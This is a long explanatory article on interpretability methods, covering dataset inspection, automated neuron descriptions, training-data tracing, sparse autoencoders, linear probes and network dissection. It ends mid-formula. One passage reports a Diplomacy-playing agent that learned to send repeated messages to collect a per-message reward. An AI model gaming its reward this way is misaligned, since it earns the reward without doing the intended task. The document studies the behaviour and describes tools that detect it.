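# Dataset inspection and concept-based methods for explaining what neural networks represent

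## What it means for a network to represent something

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Developers don't write the rules it follows. Instead, training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs come close to what the developers want. The finished weights come with no explanation, so researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out what a network has learned to pick out in its inputs, such as stripes, cat faces, the tense of a verb, or whether the user is a native speaker.

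Dataset inspection and concept-based methods are two common ways to explain what a neural network represents. Dataset inspection means reading the inputs that most strongly activate some part of the network, the data it was trained on, or the outputs it produces. Concept-based methods start from a concept, meaning a property that a person can name or illustrate with examples, and test whether the network's internal activity carries it. Comparing the two requires some vocabulary and some care with the verb "represent", which researchers use for several different claims.

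### From an input to a direction

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, receives a photograph of a cat as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, later ones to more complex patterns, and the last layer gives a score for each label the network can assign.

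The list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input is that layer's activation. One number in the list is a unit. Many papers say "neuron" instead, and for image networks "channel" or "filter". (A channel applies the same weights at every position in the image, so strictly speaking it yields a small map of numbers, which researchers often boil down to an average or a maximum.)

A language model processes a sentence in much the same way. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", it splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of thousands of numbers. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, compares such a list to longitude and latitude, because it specifies a point in a space, though one with thousands of dimensions instead of two. Each layer then revises the list for every token, using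 information from the tokens before it, and the last layer turns the final list into a probability for each possible next token. "Paris" should be among the most probable. Even one short sentence therefore produces an activation for each token at each layer, and researchers have to choose which ones to examine.

A direction in a network's activations is easier to picture with three numbers than with thousands. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay guide, describes a toy network with three units, which we can call A, B and C. A researcher runs many texts about cats through it, averages the activations and gets [0.8, 0, 0.35]. This average can be read as an arrow from the origin, which gives a direction with a lot of A, no B and some C. The researcher can score any activation along this direction by multiplying the matching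 numbers and adding the results. The average cat activation itself scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.76, while a text with the activation [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores 0.08. A single unit is a direction with all its weight on one number, so whatever a researcher can do with a unit, such as ranking inputs by score, also works for a direction.

Adding and subtracting directions in real models can give meaningful results. In Lee's example, the list for Paris minus the list for France plus the list for Italy gives Rome. Researchers can also add a direction to a running network's activations and see how the output changes, a technique called steering. In May 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude with a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction added at every word, and it brought up the bridge whatever the question.

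### Three bodies of data

The training data is the text or images from which the network learned its weights. The probe dataset is whatever someone runs through the trained network to study it. The outputs are what the network produces, such as labels, probabilities, paragraphs or pictures.

People most easily confuse the training data with the probe dataset. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys several methods, including network dissection, in which researchers assemble images with objects and parts already outlined, such as a bird's head, and check how well a unit's activity overlaps with the outline. These images form a probe dataset, and none of them need to have appeared in training. The "top-activating examples" that papers print beside a unit also come from a probe dataset. They are the highest-scoring inputs among those the researchers ran,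 so they cannot include a photograph left out of that dataset.

A network's training data shows what it could have learned, which may be more than it did learn. Its outputs show what it does, though quite different internal workings can produce the same output. Outsiders who can only reach a commercial model through a website can usually study only its outputs.

### Decodable, used and known

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes four things that people tend to conflate under the word "representation". An internal state may carry information about the world, that information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that later stages could use, and later stages may actually use it. The review gives the retina as an example of useful information in an unusable format. An object's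 identity can in principle be worked out from the signal leaving the eye, but not by a simple readout, so the brain needs further processing to make the identity explicit.

On the loosest conception of representation, carrying information is enough. Baker and colleagues note that any non-constant function of some data then represents that data, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Interpretability researchers usually also require that a property be *decodable*, meaning that a simple readout recovers it from the activation. The usual readout is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Simplicity matters because, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, a sufficiently expressive probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. Even a simple probe can detect the wrong property. A word's frequency correlates with its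 part of speech, so a probe that seems to detect nouns may be detecting frequency.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how language models handle yes/no questions about cause and effect, uses an unusually careful definition. It counts an answer as encoded in the activation only if three conditions hold. First, a linear readout must recover the answer that the evidence supports. Second, the same readout must give the opposite answer on a near-identical question with the causal direction reversed, which rules out a readout that merely follows the wording. Third, two control readouts, one a sham and one a random direction, must stay at chance, which rules out the possibility that an activation this large would support almost any readout. These conditions concern only what the activation contains. The paper focuses on how this differs from what the model says, and reports that the readout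 matched the supported answer more often than the model's own yes or no did.

Being able to decode information from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it, and often it doesn't. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) collected trials on which a model had picked the wrong value from several competing ones, then trained a linear probe on the final layer to predict the right value. The probe succeeded on 73.9% of these trials, about 37 times the chance rate, so the activations often contained the correct value even though the model output a different one.

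A network can also use information that probes barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image networks that count objects. These networks split a picture into patches and keep an activation for each. The researchers copied activations from one picture's run into another's to see whether the count changed. In the middle layers, swapping the activations for patches that showed objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from those patches, but swapping their activations no longer affected the answer. Someone relying on probes alone would have misidentified which layer mattered to the count.

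Evidence that a network uses information has to come from interventions like this one, which change or remove the information and test whether the output changes as expected. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways that interventions can mislead. When researchers switch off some components of a language model, later components partly make up for the loss, by different amounts on different inputs. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a component did nothing. A large effect can also be misread. If experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The song broke down because the sudden silencing upset circuits further along. The paper concludes that showing that a part matters is different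 from showing what it does.

To say that a network *knows* something is a stronger claim still. It means that the information shapes the network's answers across many situations, and in ways that fit the information's content. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical account, contrasts using a map to find one's way through Toronto with using it to soak up spilled milk. Only navigation uses the map's information about the streets. Golden Gate Claude is an intermediate case. The added direction pushed its answers towards the bridge in every context, which is good evidence of what the direction stands for. But a model that knows about the bridge should mention it when it is relevant and otherwise leave it out.

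Representations can also be wrong. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image. This person's visual system carries as much statistical information as anyone's, but the person still reaches left for a cup on the right. Correlation alone gives no grounds for calling that an error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the point to a network that judges whether things are the same or different. If an internal state that normally stands for "same" occurs when two inputs differ, and the network then gives the wrong label, it is natural to say that the network misrepresented the inputs and that this helps to explain the wrong answer. Few probing studies test whether misrepresentation explains a network's errors in this way.

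### Why researchers moved from units to directions

Some units in a neural network respond to several apparently unrelated concepts, and researchers call them polysemantic. The best-known example is unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Because of such units, we can't interpret a network in the simplest way people had hoped, by labeling each unit with the one concept it stands for.

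The toy network shows why this is a problem and how using a direction avoids it. Suppose a text about cars gives the activation [0.8, 0.5, 0]. Unit A is 0.8 for both cats and cars, so its value alone can't distinguish them. The direction "C minus B" does distinguish them, because its value is 0.35 for cats and −0.5 for cars. The activation therefore contains the information needed to separate cats from cars, spread over several units.

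Neuroscience made the same shift earlier. Hu and colleagues describe how it first studied single cells that respond to an oriented bar or a face, then turned to what many cells represent jointly. Researchers could still decode the features of a task from activity in the prefrontal cortex after excluding every individually selective neuron. Lee and colleagues report that one group working on image networks found that a weighted combination of channels represented a concept better than any one channel. Another group found that how selective a unit is can be a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. But individual units still mattered in a network that generates pictures, where removing the units associated with trees left scenes with fewer trees.

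One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own pattern across them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* shows how two units might represent five concepts. For example, unit A at 0.5 and unit B at 0 means "dog", while A at 1 and B at 0.5 means "apple". If "dog" and "heart" occur together, their patterns may add up to the one for "apple", so superposition works well only if most concepts are absent most of the time.

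A sparse autoencoder uses that rarity to search for the directions without labels. It is a second, smaller model trained on the activations of the network under study. For an activation x, it computes a list of entries z, usually much longer than x and mostly zero, and then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ, where b is a fixed offset and each dᵢ is a learned direction of length one. Training minimises the loss L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the size of the active entries (some versions limit their number instead), and λ sets the trade-off between an accurate reconstruction and a short description. In the toy network, if the learned directions included the cat direction [0.92, 0, 0.40], a single entry of about 0.87 could represent [0.8, 0, 0.35], which takes two nonzero numbers when written in terms of the units. Training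 does not provide the meaning of an entry, so somebody has to work it out afterwards, very often by reading the inputs on which the entry is largest.

Hopes for sparse autoencoders ran high in 2023 and faded over the next two years. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and that a direction labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Hu and colleagues describe the first problem more formally. The decomposition is not unique, so individual directions can change between training runs even where the wider space they span stays much the same. A sparse autoencoder also doesn't establish which information the network uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe direction for truth that affects a model's behaviour, and finds that the autoencoder's most closely aligned directions need not be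 the ones responsible for the effect.

Interest in single units has revived somewhat. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary units in one part of a language model's layers give as sparse a basis for tracing computations as sparse autoencoders do. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay arguing that the field had misread its best evidence. He had co-written the 2020 paper that made unit 4e:55 famous. He now says that the cat faces and car fronts that activate it share a V-shaped outline, and that the unit also fires for foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common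 feature.

Cammarata's numbers are striking but hard to compare. In 2023 he interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports. For a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a unit's range) have one main job. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers the work solid but warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis and the audit as preliminary, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. He also worries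 that a unit with a sensible label might do something else in combination with others. If he is right about that, directions are still necessary even if most units turn out to be readable.

### Where an explanation should start

An auditor who has to explain unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 must decide whether to start from the data, from a concept she chooses, or from the network itself. If she starts from the data, she could run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most, which is how it came to be known for responding to cats and cars. If she starts from a concept, such as V-shaped outlines, she could collect pointed and rounded objects of many kinds and test whether the network's activity separates them, but she has to think of V shapes first. She could also get candidate concepts from the network, by training a sparse autoencoder on its activations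 or a language model to describe them in words, and then check the results.

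## The case for inspecting data and outputs

The auditor has good reasons to start with photographs. A network's weights start as random numbers, and training on data turns them into a cat detector. After training, everything the network does is a response to some input. Inspecting the data therefore shows the auditor what the network learned from and, if the probe dataset is well chosen, the kinds of input it will receive in use.

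A researcher inspecting photographs also doesn't have to know what she is looking for, since a page of them may show a pattern that nobody had thought to test. Her evidence is easy to check, because a colleague who has never trained a linear probe can look at the same photographs and disagree with her.

How much outsiders can check depends on what developers publish. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of the documents behind 41 model entries from 17 families, notes that access to a model's weights does not ensure access to its training data. A developer may describe in detail how it prepared its text without saying where the text came from. For many language models, then, outsiders can study the outputs and run their own probe datasets, but they can't read the training data.

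### Reading the examples that activate a unit

To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher runs the probe dataset through the network and records the unit's activation on each input. In a language model, the unit has an activation at every token, so she keeps the highest one in each passage. She then sorts the passages by their highest activation and reads the top ten or twenty, with highlights on the words that activate the unit most strongly. The same steps work for an entry in a sparse autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, give the example of an entry that is active on "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat". Most readers would soon guess that it responds to units of measurement.

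The top examples show only a small part of what the unit does. In a dataset of 10,000 passages, the top twenty make up 0.2%. A careful reader therefore also sorts all the passages that activate the unit into ten equal groups, from weakest to strongest activation, and reads a few from each, along with some that don't activate it. If the strongest examples are all about chemistry but the weaker ones include recipes, the label "chemistry" is too narrow.

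*Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about InceptionV1, counts the range of real examples as a big advantage over images synthesised to excite a unit, which generally show only the extreme. It still prefers synthetic images for separating causes from mere correlates. For one unit, a single synthetic image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes, but a more varied set suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur. The photographs broadly agreed, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur, an object that a test set for dog heads would be unlikely to include.

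### From examples to a sentence and a score

A person can read twenty passages for one unit in a few minutes, but a sparse autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of entries. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to do the reading, and OpenAI released the resulting descriptions, which it called imperfect, for every unit in GPT-2. Most later work follows a similar plan. A language model receives passages that activate the unit, often alongside some that don't, and writes a short description such as "units of measurement". A second language model then uses the description to predict where the unit will be active in new passages, without seeing the activations.

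In the original scoring method, called simulation, the second model uses the description alone to predict the unit's activation at every token. Suppose the unit's real activations on the six words of "She ran 40 km before noon" are 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, and the model predicts 0, 0, 2, 9, 0 and 0. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists, here about 0.98. The maximum is 1, and guessing would give 0.

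Simulation is expensive. People have also traditionally run it only on passages that activate the unit, so it doesn't check whether a description wrongly covers passages that don't. Two simpler tests have largely replaced it. In detection, the second model reads whole passages and decides which of them activate the unit. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some words marked and decides whether those words activate the unit. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found both at least five times cheaper than simulation. Fuzzing agreed best with human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

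A description can score well and still describe the unit poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions against a stricter standard, which requires a unit to activate on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. Even the descriptions with the greatest confidence had high error rates.

Fuzzing scores do not always separate trained networks from networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. (A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all current language models.) They sampled 100 entries from each autoencoder,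 had another language model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where the random networks scored relatively low.

A control condition suggests why random networks can also score well. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a fresh list of random numbers every time it occurred, the scores dropped to near chance. In an ordinary random network, the same word starts from the same list each time, so an autoencoder can find an entry that is active on, say, the word "however", and a language model can describe that entry accurately. The researchers also measured how widely each entry's activation was spread over different words. It spread out in the later layers of the trained networks, as one would expect if those layers held more abstract concepts, but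 stayed concentrated on one or a few words in the random networks. The usual score did not detect this difference. A high score is therefore good evidence that a description predicts when an entry is active, but very weak evidence that the network learned the concept in training.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. These autoencoders scored almost as high on interpretability as fully trained ones (0.87 versus 0.90). The researchers also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

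The scores are also noisy in a way that matters to someone who cares about one particular unit. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same autoencoder entries repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Rewording a description made little difference to simulation and detection scores. Drawing a different random set of activating passages from the same body of text made a great deal. For three of the four scoring methods they tried, the ten best entries on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores stayed fairly steady throughout, so someone who looked only at the averages would have missed the problem. Changing the body of text also reshuffled the rankings, though that is harder to interpret, since an entry may really be specific to computer code or to encyclopedia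 articles. (Researchers studying the language model BERT had already found that a unit's apparent meaning could change with the dataset.)

Paulo and Belrose avoid some of this by leaving out the written description. They object to the assumption that a unit must have a meaning that fits in a sentence. They count an entry as interpretable if a person who has seen some examples that activate it can tell other activating examples from non-activating ones. In their test, the participant sees five short passages, four that activate an entry and one that doesn't, and tries to pick out the one that doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 entries and averaged 64%, rising to 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. About a third of the entries scored above 80% and one in seven below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the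 same entries were mostly lower but correlated with theirs at 0.83. Two people who designed the test are not an ideal panel, but the agreement is closer than for the earlier scores.

The test also gives some idea of what lies below the top examples. In one version, all five passages activated the entry, but one came from a different part of the activation range. Llama 3.1 70B identified that passage 51% of the time when it was a weak example among four of the strongest, but only around 13% of the time, worse than chance, when it was a strong example among four weak ones. If an entry measured more or less of one thing, the two tasks should be about equally hard. So stronger activation often doesn't just mean more of the same thing, and anyone who reads only the top examples will miss that.

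However, leaving out the description does not address Heap and colleagues' objection. Paulo and Belrose tested only trained models, and an entry in a random network that is active on a single word would presumably pass the intruder test easily.

### Tracing an output to documents

To find out where a network learned something, one has to search its training data instead of a probe dataset.

The simplest method is keyword search, which finds documents containing given words but misses those that express the same idea in other words. Semantic search converts each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. It handles paraphrase well but tends to return documents that discuss the subject of the query, even when the user wants examples of it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and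 colleagues (2025) searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop" and got a text discussing corrupted memory. They found text that actually repeats itself ("de la peur et de la peur et") by searching with the entries of a sparse autoencoder, one of which responds to repetitive output.

Exact-match tracing finds the pieces of a model's output that occur word for word in its training data. The best-known tool is OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the training data of its Olmo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes searching 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about four and a half seconds.

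The tool is fast because the training data is sorted in advance. Suppose the whole training set were "the cat sat". The tool lists the text from each word onwards ("the cat sat", "cat sat", "sat") and puts the list in alphabetical order. If the model writes "cat slept", the tool finds where that phrase would fall in the list. The entry with the longest matching beginning must be one of the two neighbours, so a single lookup shows that the training set contains "cat" but not "cat slept". Each step of a lookup halves the part of the list left to search, so 4.6 trillion positions take only about 42 steps. The tool runs a lookup from every position in the response in parallel and discards matches that lie inside longer ones.

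Most of the remaining matches are uninteresting, since any fluent text shares many short phrases with the internet. The tool therefore multiplies the relative frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or unusual. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by a standard keyword measure of relevance to the whole conversation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a short biography of Celine Dion, where the matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". A user can open the documents containing these phrases and judge whether the documents are reliable.

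Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as the cause of the output, or as support for it. The matches are also only moderately relevant, with GPT-4o giving the first document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50 on a scale from 0 to 3. Small changes of wording can break the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the variables in code snippets and tried to find the originals. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable, but fell well behind beyond fifteen tokens because each new name splits the match.

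Exact matches also seem to explain little about a model's judgements. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced the answers an Olmo model gave to moral questions. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The low share for decisions is expected because a decision takes only a few words, but a match on the decision itself still reveals almost nothing about why the model made it.

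The search itself needs fewer computing resources than it used to. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) stores the sorted text in compressed form and builds its index 18 times faster than the previous best version of that approach. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Ai2 has built OLMoTrace into its newer Olmo 3 models.

Researchers use influence functions to go beyond finding matching documents and estimate how much a training document shaped a particular answer. Liu and colleagues considered these functions too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens, but sampling makes them usable. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how two outside researchers, Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty, investigated where Olmo 3's social reasoning comes from. They sampled 5.68 million of its roughly 1.26 billion training documents, spread over 576 categories, and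 estimated each category's influence on four benchmarks. Answers about people's feelings and intentions drew unusually heavily on literature, customer support and other dialogue-heavy writing. Answers on the other benchmarks drew more on technical documentation and science writing.

They then tested the estimate by making Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category. Its score on social reasoning fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. Ai2 doesn't report the size of the difference, and it has an interest in showing that open data is useful. But this is the right kind of test because it checks whether the training data has a causal effect, as interventions do for activations. Nobody outside the company that built a model could run this test if the training data were secret.

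### Comparing outputs at scale

A few thousand responses are too many for a person to read, and having a language model read them all is slow and expensive. Jiang and colleagues instead use sparse autoencoder entries as tags. They run each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record how strongly each of 65,536 entries activates anywhere in the text. An entry described as "mentions of dogs" then marks the texts that mention dogs. The reader only needs the text, so the method can be applied to the output of any model, including one whose weights are secret.

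The simplest of their four tasks is finding differences between sets of texts. For each tag, they compute how often it occurs in one model's responses and subtract the highest frequency among the other models. They collected responses to 1,000 chat prompts and found that Grok 4 clarified ambiguities more often than nine other leading models. The difference was 20 percentage points after a separate language model checked the responses. One prompt described eggs going in and out of a carton and then asked how many had "left the basket". Grok 4 pointed out that there was no basket and gave different answers for different readings of the question.

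They compared the cost with two methods in which a language model reads the responses in pairs and proposes differences, which it then either summarises or clusters. The totals, in millions of tokens, were:

| Comparison | Autoencoder tags | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three recent models, each against other leading models | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B, the model it was built from | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
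| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a note that it is being evaluated or deployed | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The saving is largest when many models are compared, because the tags can be reused, while the language model has to process everything again for each comparison. These figures apply when the autoencoder has already been trained and labelled.

The researchers next look for tags that occur together more often than expected. If tag *i* occurs in a share p(i) of the texts, and *i* and *j* occur together in a share p(i,j), the pair's score is log[p(i,j) / (p(i)p(j))] divided by −log p(i,j). Two tags that each occur in 1% of texts, and always together, get the maximum score of 1. The researchers drop pairs with similar descriptions, such as "dog" and "pet", because these are obvious. To test the method, they hid ten texts with an odd pattern, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary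 ones. The tags recovered the planted patterns. A language model that read the whole collection found them with some orderings of the texts but not with others.

The remaining tasks are clustering and search. Ordinary embeddings grouped 1,000 solutions to school maths problems by subject, such as money or time. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the tags about reasoning, the groups reflected how the solutions were written, for example whether they marked the steps with "First" and "Then". In search, the tags generally matched or beat the alternatives when the query described a property of the text, such as the repetitive loop.

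Their most persuasive example concerns Tulu 3, a model whose training data is public. In a sample of 10,000 training conversations, tags for maths, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompt tended to occur with a tag for "hope" in the response. The reason was obvious from the conversations, as many of the maths answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". When the researchers gave Tulu 3 new prompts, they found that it had learned to use the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and featured a character, and sometimes on coding problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned from the same base model, never used it. It's hard to imagine anyone choosing "hope in answers to maths problems" in advance as a concept to test for.

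The set of tags is incomplete, though. Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder from Goodfire and found descriptions for only 61,521 of its entries. They suggest this may be because Goodfire had removed many harmful features, and someone looking for harmful behaviour would want those tags.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a model in training. They studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results. The model was playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, make alliances and often break them. Two training runs produced 6,400 records of play, each about 50,000 tokens long. The researchers tagged a sample of these records using an autoencoder with 262,000 entries, looked for tags that became more or less common during training, and then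 had a language model group related tags. One group showed the agent, which was playing France, increasingly adopting the persona of Napoleon.

Another tag identified duplicate messages. In training, the agent earned 0.02 points per message, so it isn't surprising that it learned to send the same one repeatedly. But when the researchers checked the examples by hand, they found that it had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Simple text matching confirmed both behaviors. The tags also distinguished the successful run from a failed one about three training steps before the rewards did. Nearly all of this early difference came from one tag, for correctly ending a phase of the game.

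To test whether such findings were useful, Yan and colleagues showed language models pairs of 250-token extracts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. They counted a finding as useful if knowing it significantly improved the models' answers. 90% of the grouped tags were useful, compared with 45% of single tags and 21% of the findings that a language model produced by summarising the games. The summaries mostly concerned long-term strategy, so the short extracts put them at a disadvantage. Three experts had rated the summaries slightly more helpful than the grouped tags.

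The researchers also added ten of the findings to an untrained model's instructions, and its average score rose by 14%, from 38.2 to 43.7. They report this increase as clearly significant (p = 0.006), but that p-value is consistent with twenty games per condition, and they describe ten. With ten games, the p-value would be just above 0.05 if the spreads they report are standard deviations.

The findings helped people less than they helped the language models. When 32 volunteers tried the same early-or-late task, a finding about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points. A finding that the agent switched into foreign languages lowered their accuracy by 28 points, partly because several of the pairs they saw contained no foreign language.

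## The case for testing named concepts

Sometimes an auditor already knows which concept she is worried about. For example, networks that detect skin cancer in photographs can rely on surgical skin markings or band-aids instead of the lesion, as Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) note in *ICON decomposition*. She can test for band-aids by collecting photographs with and without them and checking whether the network's activations distinguish the two sets. This is quicker than looking for band-aids in the top-activating examples for thousands of units.

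Testing a named concept lets people choose what to ask about a network. A doctor can test for the signs she uses in her own diagnoses, and a regulator can test for sex or race, even if the network's developers never labelled either. An auditor can take her own photographs of a concept instead of relying on an existing dataset. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, found that 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough for some tests. The result is a number that another researcher can recompute with different pictures, and a large change counts against the claim. By contrast, someone who inspects a unit's top twenty photographs and finds band-aids in four of them has to judge whether four is a lot.

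### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare linear probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. A thermometer doesn't heat the room, and training a probe leaves the network's own weights alone. For an activation h, the probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W has one row of weights for each possible answer. Multiplying a row by h gives that answer a score, and b adds a fixed offset to each score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If "band-aid" scores 2 and "no band-aid" scores 0, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Training adjusts only W and b. With two possible answers, the probe is equivalent to a single direction and a cut-off.

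As with the retina, information can be present in a layer without being easy to read out, and a probe measures only how easily it can be read out. Later layers can't add information about the photograph, yet probes usually do better on them. In ResNet-50, an image network, Alain and Bengio's probes for the correct label were wrong 94% of the time after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

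A probe can do well on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, and its random layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe's accuracy therefore needs a baseline.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking whether a probe can learn random labels as well as real ones. They trained probes to recover parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018, using a standard set of 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so that "dog" might always be tag 12. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the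 control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes predict real parts of speech almost equally well. But the large nonlinear probe predicts nonsense labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy reveals little about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer makes it much more selective and barely lowers its accuracy, whereas dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, hardly helps. The control can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's second layer gives slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

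*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this control because it always gives a word the same tag, even though a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor imitation of a language task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores probes by how compactly they can encode the labels, so a probe that needs to be complex scores worse. This removes the need to tune the probe's size until it becomes selective.

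The general idea has lasted, though researchers now fit the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama and Qwen language models to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. Early positions in the reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffled the success labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. (The scale is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where guessing gives 0.5.)

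*Understanding AI from the Inside* goes a little too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activation encodes the property. A probe that detects nouns by their frequency would look selective even though it was detecting frequency, because frequency would not help it predict random tags.

### Matching units to labelled regions

Network dissection looks for single units that match a concept, whereas a probe may draw on every unit in a layer. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged several image collections in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials, and added labels for textures, scenes and colours. They then compared every unit with 1,197 concepts.

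For each unit, they find the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. The positions above that level form the unit's active region. They enlarge this region to the size of the photograph and compare it with the concept's outline:

IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one region)

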